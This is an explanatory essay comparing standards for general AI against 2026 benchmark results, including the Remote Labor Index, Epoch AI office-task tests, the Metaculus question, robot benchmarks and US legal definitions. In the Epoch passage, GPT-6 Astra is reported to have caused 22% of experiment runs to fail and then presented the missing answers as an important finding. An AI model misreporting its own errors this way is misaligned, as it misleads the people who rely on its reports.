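Nobody has measured how much of all economically valuable work AI can do, but one benchmark covers a part that requires neither proofs nor chores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on online platforms, had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

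An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six in 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 100 projects. Better models were only part of the reason for the rise, because by the middle of 2026 the testers were also giving agents more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

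Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly 59% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical labour, so a lack of physical skill can't explain any of these failures, and the cause must lie in the model or the software around it. A model that helps with open problems in physics therefore still has weaknesses in computer work that neither its scientific results nor its failure at a physical chore would reveal.

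Most of this work, unlike a proof, cannot be checked exactly. One client wanted a 60-second cartoon advertisement that would build trust in a tree-care company, and no program can certify that a cartoon does that. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, when people had put it at 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the model to discover this, whereas Lean would have rejected a proof with a comparable gap.

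The projects also confirm that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. The models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some coding jobs that take people hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

A score of 41.3% does not show that Fable 5.2 lacks human-level general intelligence, because it had to match a specialist in every field. An architect who couldn't animate or mix audio would fail most of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this standard with the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a single well-educated adult. The score also doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of remote jobs, because the index leaves out work that requires dealing with people or waiting for results, and each project starts with a client who knows what to ask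 for.

Tests on salaried office work suggest that the missing parts matter. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a human employee who submitted any of their results would have had to redo or revise it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Proving a theorem doesn't involve setting up an experiment, so a proof is little evidence of this kind of judgement. A few weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the successors to the two best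 models didn't meet Epoch's standard either.

These results make it fairly clear that no system met OpenAI's definition by December 2026. Suppose again that a third of all work is physical, and that Fable 5.2 would do as well on the rest as it did on the freelance projects. It would then match professionals on 0.413 × 2/3, or about 28%, of economically valuable work. That estimate is probably too high, because the index leaves out work with people and counts ties as successes, whereas the charter requires AI to outperform humans.

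### The Metaculus question

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted the date of the first general AI system. Their question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, against judges who try hard to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
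- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A system would get no credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The physical task is compulsory, but the argument from paralysis only partly applies to it, because the system has to succeed "when equipped with appropriate actuators". Its makers can therefore give it the best hands available, and a failure can be blamed on the hands only if no existing hands are good enough. One successful assembly is enough. Building the car requires precise handling and many steps in the right order, but it avoids much of the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the kit includes all the parts and instructions for assembling them.

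The system must also be "unified", a condition that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies from Metaculus. For example, it must be able to name the parts and report its progress while it builds the model car. A company could not qualify by connecting a theorem-prover to a separate robot that only builds model cars.

Manifold's copy seems to preserve an older version of the exam requirement, with a minimum of 75% in every subject as well as an average of 90%. The February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has only the average, so excellent results in some subjects can make up for poor ones in others.

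Between February and early December, the forecasters' estimate moved from April 2033 to 15 April 2030. They therefore did not think that any system had met all four conditions, despite the year's results in mathematics, but they expected one to do so about three years sooner.

Robot control had also begun to improve quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best controller completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November. In the previous year, it had risen only from 17% to 25%. Playground, which evaluates robot controllers for their developers, attributes the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models hold the first two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots.

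This is some evidence that the same system can improve at both mathematics and physical tasks, which trials of older language models gave little reason to expect. But Playground also found that the robots were slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

### Seven standards compared

| Standard | Does research mathematics count? | Do physical tasks count? | Verdict, December 2026 |
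|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' three tiers | Yes, as evidence for the top tier, which AGI doesn't require | No | Met |
| *Levels of AGI* | As one cognitive task among many | No, though they would add generality | At least "emerging"; "competent" not established |
| Scale by Hendrycks and colleagues | No, the tests stop at calculus | No | Not established; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 and AGI requires 100% |
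| Chollet's efficiency of learning | Only if the system learned the skill efficiently | On the same condition | No pass mark; top score on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize doesn't treat as proof of AGI |
| Coffee test | No | Yes, they are most of the test | No known pass |
| OpenAI's charter | Barely, as a tiny share of paid work | Yes, as a large share of paid work | Not met |
| Metaculus question | No | Yes, one compulsory task | Not met; forecast for April 2030 |

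Chen and colleagues' standard is the only one of the seven that the leading systems clearly meet. *Levels of AGI* is the hardest of the others to judge. It requires a "competent" general system to equal the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The freelance and office results suggest that the systems of late 2026 still fell short, but many of the freelancers were probably better than the median skilled adult.

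More proofs would not change any of the negative verdicts. If AI systems solved every remaining famous problem next year, their scores on the Hendrycks scale would stay the same, they would still have to make coffee and assemble the model Ferrari to pass those tests, and their mathematical work would count as only a tiny share of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition.

Better robots would change more. A robot that outperformed people at every manual job could presumably pass the coffee test and assemble the car. With the illustrative figures used earlier, it would also raise AI's share of economically valuable work from 28% to about 61%. That would meet OpenAI's definition if AI also outperformed the professionals it now only matches. Physical ability would not raise a system's score on the Hendrycks scale, though. GPT-5 scored zero there for storing new memories, and a system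 that still scored zero on this could not get above 90% overall, however good it was at mathematics.

Chollet's formula sets no threshold for AGI, but in December 2024 he suggested an informal one. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Taken literally, this standard includes physical ability, because tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is still easy for people and hard for AI. However, all of Chollet's own tests take place on a screen.

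Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that uses physical tasks to measure learning. Language models control the same simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. Each model gets five practice attempts at a job, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then has to do the job in scenes with different rooms and lighting. Because the robot is the same for every model, a large difference between two models' scores must come from how they control it and what they learned.

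### Choosing a test to suit the purpose

Which standard to use depends on what someone wants to predict. A person forecasting when machines will take over manual work needs physical tests, because progress in mathematics can be badly misleading. Between August 2025 and August 2026, AI systems began to settle famous problems such as the unit distance conjecture, but over roughly the same period Playground found no measurable progress on robot tasks that require precision. In the next three months, the leading controller's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold. Only robot tests could have revealed the initial lack of progress or the later gain.

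Someone judging the danger from systems that write software or do research can make the opposite mistake. An official who saw Claude Mythos Preview fail most of its attempts at kitchen tasks with a robot arm might have concluded that such models were too limited to be dangerous. Anthropic offers its newest model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the version for work in those fields. Poor performance with a robot is no reason to relax those restrictions, because breaking into a computer network doesn't require physical skill.

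Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to that danger, so it is safer to test the dangerous ability itself. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Some benchmark designers already choose tasks to suit a benchmark's purpose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) use 11 fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including cybersecurity, chip design and AI research. They omit industries such as government and real estate, and think other designers are mistaken to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be a poor way to predict what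 will happen to the average worker, and none of the 11 fields is manual labour.

### How US laws define the systems they cover

Legislators usually aim to prevent serious harm, and their definitions mostly avoid the question of general intelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. Under the bill, a system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California adopted the same threshold that month in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A theorem-prover or a robot controller trained with that much computing would exceed the threshold regardless of what it could do.

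The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines artificial superintelligence, this time in terms of abilities. Such a system would match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially be able to escape human control. Software with no physical abilities could satisfy this definition.

Physical ability does appear in an older federal law, the defence authorisation act for 2019. One of its descriptions of AI covers systems that solve tasks requiring humanlike perception, cognition, communication or physical action, among other abilities. A system needs only one of these abilities, so a language model and a warehouse robot can both count as AI.

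None of these definitions depends on physical ability, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks or the misuse of biology. A law that covered only systems able to do housework could exempt a model capable of hacking a power company. The computing threshold avoids that mistake, but a developer who found a way to train an equally dangerous system with less computing would escape it. The definition of superintelligence is closer to what legislators worry about, but a court applying it would have to decide which domains count and how many of them amount to "most".
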